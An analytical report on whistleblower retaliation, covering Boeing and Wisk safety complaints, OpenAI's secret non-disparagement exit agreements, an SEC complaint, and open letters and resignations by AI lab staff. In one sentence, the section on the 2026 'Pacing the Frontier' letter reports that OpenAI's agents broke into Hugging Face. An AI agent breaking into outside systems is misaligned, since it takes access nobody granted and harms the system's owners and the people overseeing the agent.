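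The FAA's finding makes the engineer's account of retaliation more believable, because it rules out the possibility that Boeing removed him simply for being wrong. But the agency confirmed only the problems with suppliers, and the committee relies on his word for the reasons behind his removal and ratings. The committee also cites newer defects in parts from the same suppliers, including fittings made from the wrong titanium alloy on more than 450 aircraft. These support his general complaint about oversight, although they are different defects from the ones he reported.

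Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 about gaps in the 787's fuselage. Boeing assembles the fuselage from large composite sections, and workers are supposed to fill any gap between them wider than a few thousandths of an inch. Salehpour said Boeing had left some gaps unfilled and used excessive force to close others, which he feared would weaken the joints over many years of flying. He said that after he warned his managers, they told him not to cause delays, excluded him from meetings, threatened him and moved him to the 777.

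Boeing responded that Salehpour's claims about the 787's structure were inaccurate and that it prohibits retaliation. It said it had put a test airframe through many more flight cycles than an airliner flies in service and found no fatigue in the structure. The FAA opened an investigation. Boeing's test is strong evidence if the joints on the test airframe were like the ones he described, but much weaker if workers had fitted them more carefully. Even if he was wrong about the danger, his managers may have treated him as he said, though his account of the threats and meetings rests largely on his own word.

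### The Wisk lawsuit of 2026

In a newer case, Briahna O'Neill, a former software manager at the Boeing subsidiary Wisk Aero, has sued the company in a California court for wrongful termination and retaliation. Wisk is developing an air taxi designed to fly without a pilot on board. O'Neill alleges that the company reduced or changed its software testing to keep the aircraft on schedule (Walsh, *Former Wisk Manager Sues Over Alleged eVTOL Software Testing Issues*, 2026). Her main concern was the vehicle management system, which handles flight control and navigation, because nobody on board could correct an error in it.

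O'Neill says she used the company's internal safety channels. Wisk fired her in March 2025, weeks after her second report, according to *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit over rushed software* (Popa, 2026). The suit alleges that Wisk cut FAA-required testing to meet a deadline for flying in 2025. Wisk declined to comment because of the litigation, and Boeing also declined. As of July 2026, O'Neill had not proven any of her claims in court.

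The case may depend largely on what the FAA required at that stage. Wisk's aircraft was still a prototype, and a company can have good reasons to change a test plan before asking the FAA to certify a design for passengers. O'Neill also claims discrimination, so a court may have to consider more than one motive for her dismissal. If the case goes to trial, Wisk will have to give its own account of the tests, whereas Boeing did not have to give a public account in Ewbank's case.

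### The methods of retaliation alleged

Most of the people in these cases kept their jobs, at least for a while. They describe treatment such as reassignment or low ratings. Managers routinely do these things for ordinary reasons, so retaliation is hard to distinguish from normal management.

| Method alleged | Who alleges it | Evidence beyond the person's word |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from a project, or an unwanted transfer | Barnett, Bickeboeller, Salehpour | Little, as the moves can be checked but the motive is disputed |
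| Exclusion from meetings | Salehpour | None made public |
| Poor ratings | Barnett, Bickeboeller | For Barnett, his review and a manager's email |
| Pressure to leave problems out of writing | Barnett, Ewbank | For Barnett, his review and corrective plan |
| Blocked applications for other jobs | Barnett | Boeing's changing explanations, and secondhand remarks |
| Threats | Salehpour, and Kucera at GE | For Kucera, the coaching plan |
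| Dismissal | O'Neill | The timing, with the reason untested |

Claims about poor ratings have some support from outside these cases. In 2024, the union SPEEA described two engineers who were marked down at the request of other managers. One left, and the other filed a complaint through Speak Up. Boeing had to report the complaint to the FAA because it concerned engineers with duties delegated by the agency. According to the union, Boeing told the engineer that the case did not meet the legal definition of interference or retaliation, closed it, and refused to show the union the report. Boeing may have been right about the law, but the engineer and the union could not check its reasoning without the report.

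Several complainants also cite timing as evidence of retaliation. Barnett's rating fell a month after an ethics complaint, and Wisk fired O'Neill weeks after her second report. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the person complained. If an employee files a complaint every two months, half of that employee's setbacks would come within a month after a complaint by coincidence. For someone who made only two reports in two years, more than a month apart, the figure would be about 8 percent. Barnett raised problems continually, so the timing of any one setback is weak evidence of its cause, and his case depends much more on what his managers wrote. Timing is better evidence for a person who rarely complained, though a worsening relationship with a manager could lead to both the report and the dismissal.

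Unlike the other methods, pressure to keep problems out of writing can prevent any record of the pressure itself. Barnett's case is well documented partly because he kept sending emails and his managers objected in writing. If a manager had given the same instruction by phone and the employee had followed it, neither the defect nor the instruction would be on record. An investigator who finds no emails about a problem therefore cannot assume that nobody raised it.

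## OpenAI's exit agreements

Boeing could mark Barnett down for his emails only while he worked there, but until May 2024 OpenAI used contracts meant to stop employees from ever criticizing the company after they left. The contracts leaked, so their wording is not in dispute. People still disagree about which executives knew of the terms and how many former employees would otherwise have spoken out.

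### How the agreements worked

OpenAI's documents call employees' equity "units," and employees tend to regard vested units as already theirs. But under the incorporation documents of the company that handles OpenAI's equity, former employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days. Many companies ask departing staff for a general release, which is normally a promise not to sue the employer over past events, so an employee who read this clause had little reason to expect anything worse.

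Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024) that the release also included a non-disparagement clause, which forbade former employees to criticize OpenAI, with no end date. The LessWrong forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) quotes the wording, which covers "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party that are reasonably calculated to harm the company's reputation. Disparaging statements, unlike defamatory ones, can be true, so the clause could cover accurate criticism. Anyone who broke the promise would be liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur."

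Another clause required the employee to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever." Former employees therefore could not explain their silence or tell colleagues who were thinking of leaving what to expect. In return for accepting these terms, the employee kept the units they had already earned.

In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI also gave departing employees only seven days to sign the exit documents. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days." Another employee asked for two more weeks, and a representative wrote back that not signing "could impact your equity." The deadline seems to have been partly a bluff, since the company always gave more time to people who insisted, according to *OpenAI Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024). But an employee who did not know that might have signed before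 finding a lawyer.

One former employee declined to sign and found a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and said instead that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, the share sales that the company occasionally permits. He would still own the units, but he might have to wait years to get any money for them.

The incorporation documents gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. They also let it reduce the vested equity of anyone it fired to zero. That clause could matter even to employees who had no plans to leave, since being fired for criticism could threaten their equity as well as their job. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI claimed a right to buy units back at "fair market value," which it officially put at $0.

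OpenAI had used non-disparagement terms since at least 2017, when it was still a nonprofit and had no equity. In 2019, it added a threat to departing employees' equity.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and the Vox reports

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's governance division in 2022 and resigned in 2024. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than people). He refused to sign the exit agreement. In the LessWrong thread *simeon_c's Shortform*, he estimated that the equity he was giving up would have been at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. The Wikipedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* values the equity at about $2 million.

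Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to keep his ability to criticize OpenAI later, but was not yet sure what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention. He still had a duty of confidentiality under an agreement he signed when he joined, so he could call the company reckless but could not support the claim with anything he had learned in confidence. The same is true of former employees whom OpenAI later released from the non-disparagement clause.

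The LessWrong post names three former employees besides Kokotajlo who either did not sign the agreement or never received it: Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger. Mowshowitz's claim that everyone before Kokotajlo signed is therefore probably too strong. But Kokotajlo said publicly what his refusal would cost, and journalists took notice.

Vox published Kelsey Piper's first report on May 17, 2024. OpenAI responded that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Altman apologized on X. He repeated that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, said the provision should never have been in any company document, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

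Piper's second report, on May 22, published documents that made this harder to believe. Altman had signed the incorporation documents on April 10, 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that told employees they had to sign a release to keep their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Kwon told staff in a leaked message that the provision had existed since 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier.

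Altman had the chance to read the clauses before signing, but his signature doesn't prove that he did. Chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers, and these ones set up a holding company. Kwon has a weaker claim to ignorance because the letter he signed stated the condition in one plain sentence. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI claimed to have noticed the problem in February 2024, yet Lightcap's signature is on documents from April 29 with the same kind of language, so ignorance cannot explain that later use.

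Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in an April 2025 court declaration, accusing Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the agreements (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). OpenAI did not comment directly on the accusation. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he said that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he had money to lose if the company suffered. His declaration adds testimony about what Altman told staff, but the signed documents are better evidence of what Altman could have known.

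The agreements count as suppression whoever knew about them. The executives' knowledge matters more for whether employees should trust the company's later promises.

### The release of former employees

On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units," whether or not they had signed. It also said it was removing the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and releasing former staff from it, unless the clause was mutual, meaning OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said the release covered "a majority" of past employees. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that some senior people, such as Dario Amodei, who left to co-found Anthropic, had negotiated mutual terms and were still bound by them.

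BW People's *OpenAI Ends Non-Disparagement Clause For Employees* reported that Andrew Carr, who had left OpenAI in 2021, published the memo he received. Beth Barnes, the head of research at METR, also said that OpenAI had released her. The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but counted only five who had publicly reported their release by then.

This gap is smaller than it looks. The figure of 500 comes from a list of former employees, not from signed contracts. Chris Painter of METR, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Safety Institute and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service all said they had never signed. The secrecy clause may also have discouraged people from announcing their release. One former employee wrote in the comments that OpenAI's email had freed them from the non-disparagement clause but not from the promise to hide that it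 existed. They spoke publicly only after asking for and receiving permission from the human resources department. The low count is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI failed to release people, and better evidence that the contract had made them cautious.

There were also doubts about whether the release was binding. Some of the emails said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, but that intention could change. Another signer pointed out that the original contract allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, so it was unclear whether an email could change it.

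The May memo also did not mention tender offers. When Piper asked whether OpenAI would shut critics out of them, a spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work." This did not answer the question, because the threat had concerned what people signed. CNBC reported the following month that OpenAI would let current and former employees take part in the sales on equal terms. Kokotajlo had confirmed in May that he still had his vested equity.

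Former employees can worry about their equity even when the company has not threatened it. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started a company. Ho described his vested OpenAI equity, which he could not yet sell, as a "huge proportion of my net worth" and said he was stressing about what would happen to it. He did not say that this affected what he was willing to say about OpenAI.

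### What one public criticism could cost

The agreement made public criticism financially risky for former employees. The expected cost of a criticism is the value of the former employee's vested equity multiplied by the probability they believe they have of losing it. For someone with $2 million in equity, even a 5 percent chance means an expected cost of $100,000 for one blog post or interview. If they publish ten criticisms, each with its own 5 percent risk, they have about a 40 percent chance of losing the equity at some point, and an expected cost of about $800,000.

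For a family with most of its wealth in one company, a 5 percent risk of losing $2 million is worse than a certain loss of $100,000, the expected loss. If the $2 million is 85 percent of the family's wealth, as Kokotajlo estimated for his own equity, the family has about $2.35 million in all. Economists often assume that losing half of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth. On that assumption, the family would give up about $213,000 to avoid the risk, more than twice the expected loss. If the warning is useful, nearly all of the benefit goes to other people.

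Nobody knows how likely former employees thought they were to lose their equity. OpenAI never took anyone's equity, so 5 percent may be too high, but even at half a percent the expected loss is $10,000. A critic could also owe damages and legal fees. Many criticisms are about fairly small matters, and hardly anyone would pay that much to make one.

OpenAI's record of never canceling equity is weak evidence that its threat to do so was harmless. The company would have had nobody to punish if the threat had frightened every former employee into signing and keeping quiet, though the record could have been the same if nobody had taken the clause seriously. Enforcing the clause would also have made it public, so OpenAI had a reason to threaten people but avoid a public fight. The secrecy clause made it hard for employees to find out from each other whether the company ever carried out its threats.

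The agreement may not have been valid. *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a forum post, argued that it was completely unenforceable because contract law generally does not allow one side to impose new terms on the other without giving anything in return. The post's author had not seen the contracts or researched California law. A former employee who had taken legal advice reached a similar view in the LessWrong comments. The argument might win in court, but someone with a week to decide would have to risk most of their savings to test it.

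The same commenter's account gives some reason to doubt that the clause silenced many people. The commenter had signed the agreement and later sold their equity to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work. They could not recall ever weighing the financial penalties, and had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. Signing probably had some effect, but mainly because they wanted a reputation for keeping promises.

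In this person's experience, other things did more to discourage criticism of AI labs. Confidentiality agreements already forbid any criticism based on what an employee saw at the lab. A lab can also retaliate informally, for example by collaborating less with a critic or making life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. Many researchers also want to be seen as neutral experts, not campaigners.

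This account comes from one person who says it never occurred to them that OpenAI could take the equity, so it is weaker evidence about people who had received an email threatening exactly that. Piper found that most of the former employees whom OpenAI pressured gave in. Some of them may have had nothing critical to say, so a clause against criticism would hardly have restricted them. By April 2025, 12 former employees, including Kokotajlo and Markov, had accused OpenAI in a court filing of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Most had held jobs in AI safety or policy. The filing suggests that people with strong criticisms voiced them once they were free to, although Kokotajlo had been free to all along.

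### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The exit agreements also raised the question of whether former employees could warn the government. One or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC, alleging that the company had illegally barred staff from warning regulators about the risks of its technology. Their lawyers then wrote to the SEC's chair on July 1, 2024, and The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made the matter public on July 13.

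The complaint relies mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with the SEC about a possible violation of securities law. The rule specifically covers threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement, so a company can break it without ever suing anyone. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) notes that the SEC's rules apply to privately held companies too. It lists four alleged violations in OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements:

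- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, although the agreements contained violations.
- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

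The second allegation is probably the most serious, because an employee who needs the company's permission to report it has to tell the company about the report before making it. The requirement alleged in the fourth would remove the kind of financial incentive that seems to have made employees more willing to expose fraud in healthcare.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine companies for such agreements even if the companies had since corrected them. OpenAI's changes in May would not necessarily have protected it. In 2015, in its first case about such an agreement, the SEC penalized the contractor KBR over a confidentiality statement even though KBR had agreed to change the wording and contact the people who had signed it. In a later case, in January 2024, J.P. Morgan's securities business agreed to pay $18 million over terms it had asked clients to sign.

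However, the rule concerns violations of securities law, so many warnings about AI safety fall outside it. A researcher who believes that a model could help someone build a biological weapon may have no such violation to report, unless the company misled its investors about the danger. This would have remained true even if the whistleblowers had won completely.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, took up the complaint in a letter to Altman dated August 1, 2024. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions, how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, and how many employees had asked it for permission to give information to federal authorities. Accurate figures on those requests would help show how the consent requirement worked in practice, though a count of zero would be ambiguous.

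Five senators also wrote to Altman about the complaint and the agreements. According to AIWI, nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC took direct action. The SEC can investigate a company and drop the matter without announcing either step, so this silence does not clear OpenAI, but the allegation that the agreements broke the law remains unproven.

### How unusual the terms were

Non-disparagement clauses are common in severance deals. A company offers a departing employee money it does not owe, and in return the employee agrees not to sue or criticize it. The company avoids a public quarrel with someone who may be angry about losing a job. Leaving aside the laws that limit such clauses, an employee who values the right to criticize more than the money can turn the offer down and be no worse off.

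Mowshowitz spoke to someone who writes employment agreements for work and wanted to defend OpenAI. This person argued that most of what OpenAI did was standard practice, that people who get equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, and that anyone who signs without consulting a lawyer is responsible for the result. This is a reasonable defense of asking for such a clause. But even this person thought that seven days to sign was far too short, that 21 would be more normal, and that a "release of claims" could not fairly include a secret lifelong ban on criticism.

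The most unusual part was OpenAI's threat to take away vested equity, which employees had already earned, whereas an ordinary severance deal offers people something new. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that such a threat was "egregious and unusual." It also put the strongest pressure to keep quiet on the employees who had earned the most equity, often those who had joined early or stayed longest.

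Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms, but in a milder form. In July 2024 one of its co-founders wrote on LessWrong that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. The co-founder said it had never tied them to vested equity, that their routine use conflicted with its mission, and that it had been removing them from its standard agreements since June 1. The co-founder added that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

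The co-founder also conceded that some earlier agreements had been unclear about whether people could reveal that they had signed them. If a former employee thought such an agreement was secret, it would have affected outsiders much as OpenAI's agreements did, although the employee had less to lose. Anthropic responded after the scandal at OpenAI and after LessWrong users had raised the matter, so its response is not evidence that it would have changed the terms without outside pressure.

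Much less is known about other labs. One commenter on the LessWrong post mentioned an agreement with Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, that temporarily restricted the signer from recruiting its staff or pursuing its business. The commenter called it far more normal than OpenAI's, and such restrictions do not prevent criticism. No comparable leak has revealed the standard exit papers of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The lack of a leak is weak evidence about what those papers contain, since OpenAI kept its own terms secret for years.

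The public record also doesn't show whether Boeing used comparable contracts. The congressional investigations focused on certification and production, so they might not have found such a contract even if one existed. Barnett and Pierson both criticized Boeing publicly after they left, which suggests that it did not impose a lifelong ban on criticism on everyone. Boeing would also have had less leverage than OpenAI, because its shares are publicly traded and former employees can sell theirs without its permission. Its settlement with Barnett's estate was confidential, but the estate had lawyers, had already made its accusations publicly, and was receiving money it did not already own.

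## Open letters and resignations by AI lab staff

On June 4, 2024, 18 days after Vox first reported on OpenAI's exit agreements, 13 current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter asking for the freedom to warn the public. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign his exit agreement, helped organize it. Over the next two years, several well-known researchers resigned and explained why in public. Two years after the first letter, more than a thousand lab employees signed another about the pace of AI development. It is hard to infer from these letters and resignations how free the remaining employees feel to speak.

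### The right to warn letter

Eleven of the 13 people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Seven of the 13 gave their names. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by Space War. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee to sign by name, and he said he had nothing to warn about at his present or former employers.

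The signers argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. Employees could disclose this information, but confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower protections are not enough, the signers wrote, because they focus on illegal activity and many AI risks "are not yet regulated."

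The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would give current and former employees a "verifiably anonymous" way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organization.
3. They would support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protected trade secrets.
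4. They would not retaliate against employees who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

Under the fourth principle, employees should remain free to go to the public until an adequate anonymous process exists, after which they should use that process first.

In a statement quoted by Android Authority (2024), OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial." In the statement, OpenAI neither accepted nor rejected any of the principles. It already had part of the second principle in place, an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line, which OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* web page dates to April 2024.

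Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, objected to the letter in more detail in an exchange with other lab staff that appears in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. Achiam supported some form of whistleblower protection, but he thought that leaking a lab's confidential information could itself be dangerous and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to do it on their own judgment. He also feared the letter would undermine an informal bargain in which lab leaders let employees voice worries about AI in public as long as they kept the company's secrets. He thought product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to meetings if they might leak.

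Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered that colleagues brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her reply addresses the worry about delays well, but Achiam was mainly worried about leaks.

"Carte blanche" is an exaggeration, because the letter asked employees to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. But it left employees to judge whether a process was adequate or had failed, which would be hard for a company to plan around. Two of the signers, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, defended the clause as a way to make companies create a process that worked. Mowshowitz supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. He suggested distinguishing between firing a person who leaks, taking away their equity and suing them. That seems a sensible compromise, since a lab could fire someone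 for publishing its secrets without also trying to ruin them.

Others complained that the signers had offered little evidence. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the *Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer pointed out that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail, but the signers may also have had no details to give, and Nanda said he had none. The letter is good evidence that some employees were afraid and much weaker evidence that they were hiding knowledge of a particular danger.

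### What the labs have adopted

The labs have made the most progress on the first principle. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers before the letter appeared, and Anthropic did the same that summer.

OpenAI has made partial progress on the second. The AI safety entry in OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) covered only violations of law, regulation or company policy. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers any good-faith concern that a model could cause harm, even if no one has broken a rule. This closes, within the company, the gap that the letter had criticized in the law. Employees can use the Integrity Line anonymously, and OpenAI says it cannot see metadata that would identify them.

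But OpenAI's own Compliance team runs the line and decides, with subject experts, whether a concern goes to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. The policy provides no independent organization to hear concerns. It covers people who work for OpenAI and mentions former employees only in an appendix on the European Union, although the letter asked for a process that former employees could use too.

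Under the policy, Compliance reviews a safety concern to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are and leave the decision alone. If the process works as described, it prevents warnings from being suppressed but allows executives to overrule them, which is probably as much as any internal channel can offer.

The third principle is partly in place. OpenAI's policy allows employees to report to outside authorities without telling the company first, and gives potentially catastrophic safety issues as an example of what they can take to California's attorney general. But it lists media leaks as misconduct.

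No lab is known to have adopted the fourth principle. The nearest equivalent is in the EU appendix to OpenAI's policy, which explains that the law may protect people who go public after reporting a problem and getting no appropriate response in time. That protection comes from legislation, and the policy does not extend it to employees in San Francisco.

Anthropic has published a policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no whistleblowing policy by January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier lab's, but found no appeals process and no language making the promise against retaliation legally binding. The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing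 that these could expose trade secrets. Employees have reason to prefer legal protections because a company can rewrite its own policy.

### Why people left

The people who left had different complaints, although news reports often group their departures as safety resignations. Some said that the company had tried to silence them. Others had failed to persuade the leadership, or wanted to work independently.

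The clearest allegation of punishment comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024. He was a researcher on its superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people. By his account, which Mowshowitz summarizes, he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and he shared it with the board after a serious security incident. OpenAI gave him an official warning for sharing it. He says OpenAI later told him that the memo was the reason he was being fired instead of warned again.

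OpenAI's official reason for firing Aschenbrenner was a leak. He had shared a planning document with outside researchers, though he says he removed the confidential parts first. OpenAI has since said that the security concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. He is the only source for the company's quoted words, but if he has quoted them correctly, they are strong evidence of retaliation. It would be worse than most cases because he had taken his warning to the board, whose job was to oversee the executives.

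Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products." Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, replied that the company was committed to rigorous testing and "world-class security" and would do more safety research, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI had broken a promise to give the team 20 percent of its computing power. Leike seems to have lost an argument about resources, since the leaders knew what he wanted and did not provide it.

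Sutskever's case is harder to classify. He initially backed the board's removal of Altman in November 2023, though Altman returned after five days. *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers*, by Verma and Tiku, reports that Helen Toner, who was on the board at the time, later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. But when Sutskever left, he criticized nobody and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. Outsiders read his departure as a rebuke, but he has not confirmed this.

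Like Leike, Kokotajlo objected to OpenAI's priorities, though he is better known for the company's attempt to silence him, which came only when he left. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety." By his account, Altman claimed to agree but not much changed. Saunders, who like Leike had worked on superalignment, left in February 2024 and later compared OpenAI to the Titanic because he thought it put new products ahead of safety.

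Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on whether the world was ready for very capable AI, left in October 2024. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) placed him in the same series of exits, but he mainly said he wanted to be independent. He thought it reasonable for a company to review what its researchers publish, but he thought the limits had become too tight. OpenAI said it supported his decision. Publication review can keep a warning from the public even when nobody objects to the warning itself, so his departure is some evidence of restriction, though not of punishment. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left a month later, said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. His complaint was about the race between labs, and he did not accuse OpenAI of silencing him.

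In February 2026, researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its decision to test advertising in ChatGPT, arguing that people confide in the chatbot and that the company would be tempted to exploit this. OpenAI said advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that the world was "in peril" and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. His letter was too general to establish that Anthropic had ignored any particular warning.

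The most widely read resignation came that September. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that neither company immediately commented. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Because a manager who stayed could openly agree with Coxon, his warning is hard to describe as suppressed. The company may have heard the warning and largely accepted it without acting on it enough, at least in Coxon's view.

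### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing development. They did not ask any lab to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many of the signers he had talked to did not want a pause.

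A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day has 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) noted that the total had reached 1,324 by early August. The signers were a small share of each company's staff. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes an estimate of 9.8 percent at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn and slightly later counts of signers.

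Of the 1,134 signers, 867 (about three-quarters) gave their names. In 2024, only one of the five current employees who signed the "right to warn" letter gave their name. Hundreds of lab staff would not have signed by name if staff were generally too frightened to express concern about AI.

But the new letter was much safer to sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and both companies endorsed it. Altman had said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter criticized no employer and revealed no secrets, so it stayed within the limits Achiam had set in 2024. Achiam signed it, and so did Nanda and Ziegler from the earlier letter. Still, 267 people signed anonymously. Some may have feared their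 managers, though others may only have wanted to avoid abuse from strangers online.

A mass letter that executives favor can be a sign of pressure on staff. In November 2023 the vast majority of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned. Many had equity that depended on the company's future, and Aschenbrenner, who refused to sign, said there had been pressure to do so. Nobody seems to have alleged anything similar about *Pacing the Frontier*, but its signatures show support for a mild request more than willingness to defy an employer.

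Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the request was too mild. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about a bridge's safety as much as experts disagree about AI, the authorities would close the bridge immediately. Mowshowitz replied that stronger wording would have meant fewer signatures. Some signers went further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race," and Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment there, said that governments might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development. Both gave their names and job titles, which is better evidence of openness than the number of signatures.

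In an earlier letter, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. This letter is more informative about dissent because both companies were reportedly negotiating to take over an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, so the employees were opposing a deal that their own leaders were considering.

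Some researchers also have influence because labs cannot easily replace them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that the most elite researchers had received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that labs mostly let them say what they liked on X. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticized. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI toward supporting regulation, although the company said its position depended on how fast its technology was advancing. Junior testers and contractors have much less leverage. OpenAI also fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which suggests that it would treat a disclosure very differently from an opinion.

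Labs therefore seem to tolerate general warnings about AI much better than disclosures of specific information about their own systems. Outsiders already have plenty of general warnings, but they need the specific information to judge whether a particular model is safe to release, and confidentiality agreements cover it.

### What resignations can prove

Someone who gives up money to speak is probably sincere. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested. But sincere people can be wrong, and some people gain by leaving. After leaving OpenAI, Leike joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, and Sutskever started his own company.

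The number of public resignations is a poor measure of how often labs ignore warnings, because it leaves out employees who persuade a manager to fix the problem, give up and stay for the salary, or leave quietly. Hubinger's agreement with Coxon became news because Coxon had resigned first.

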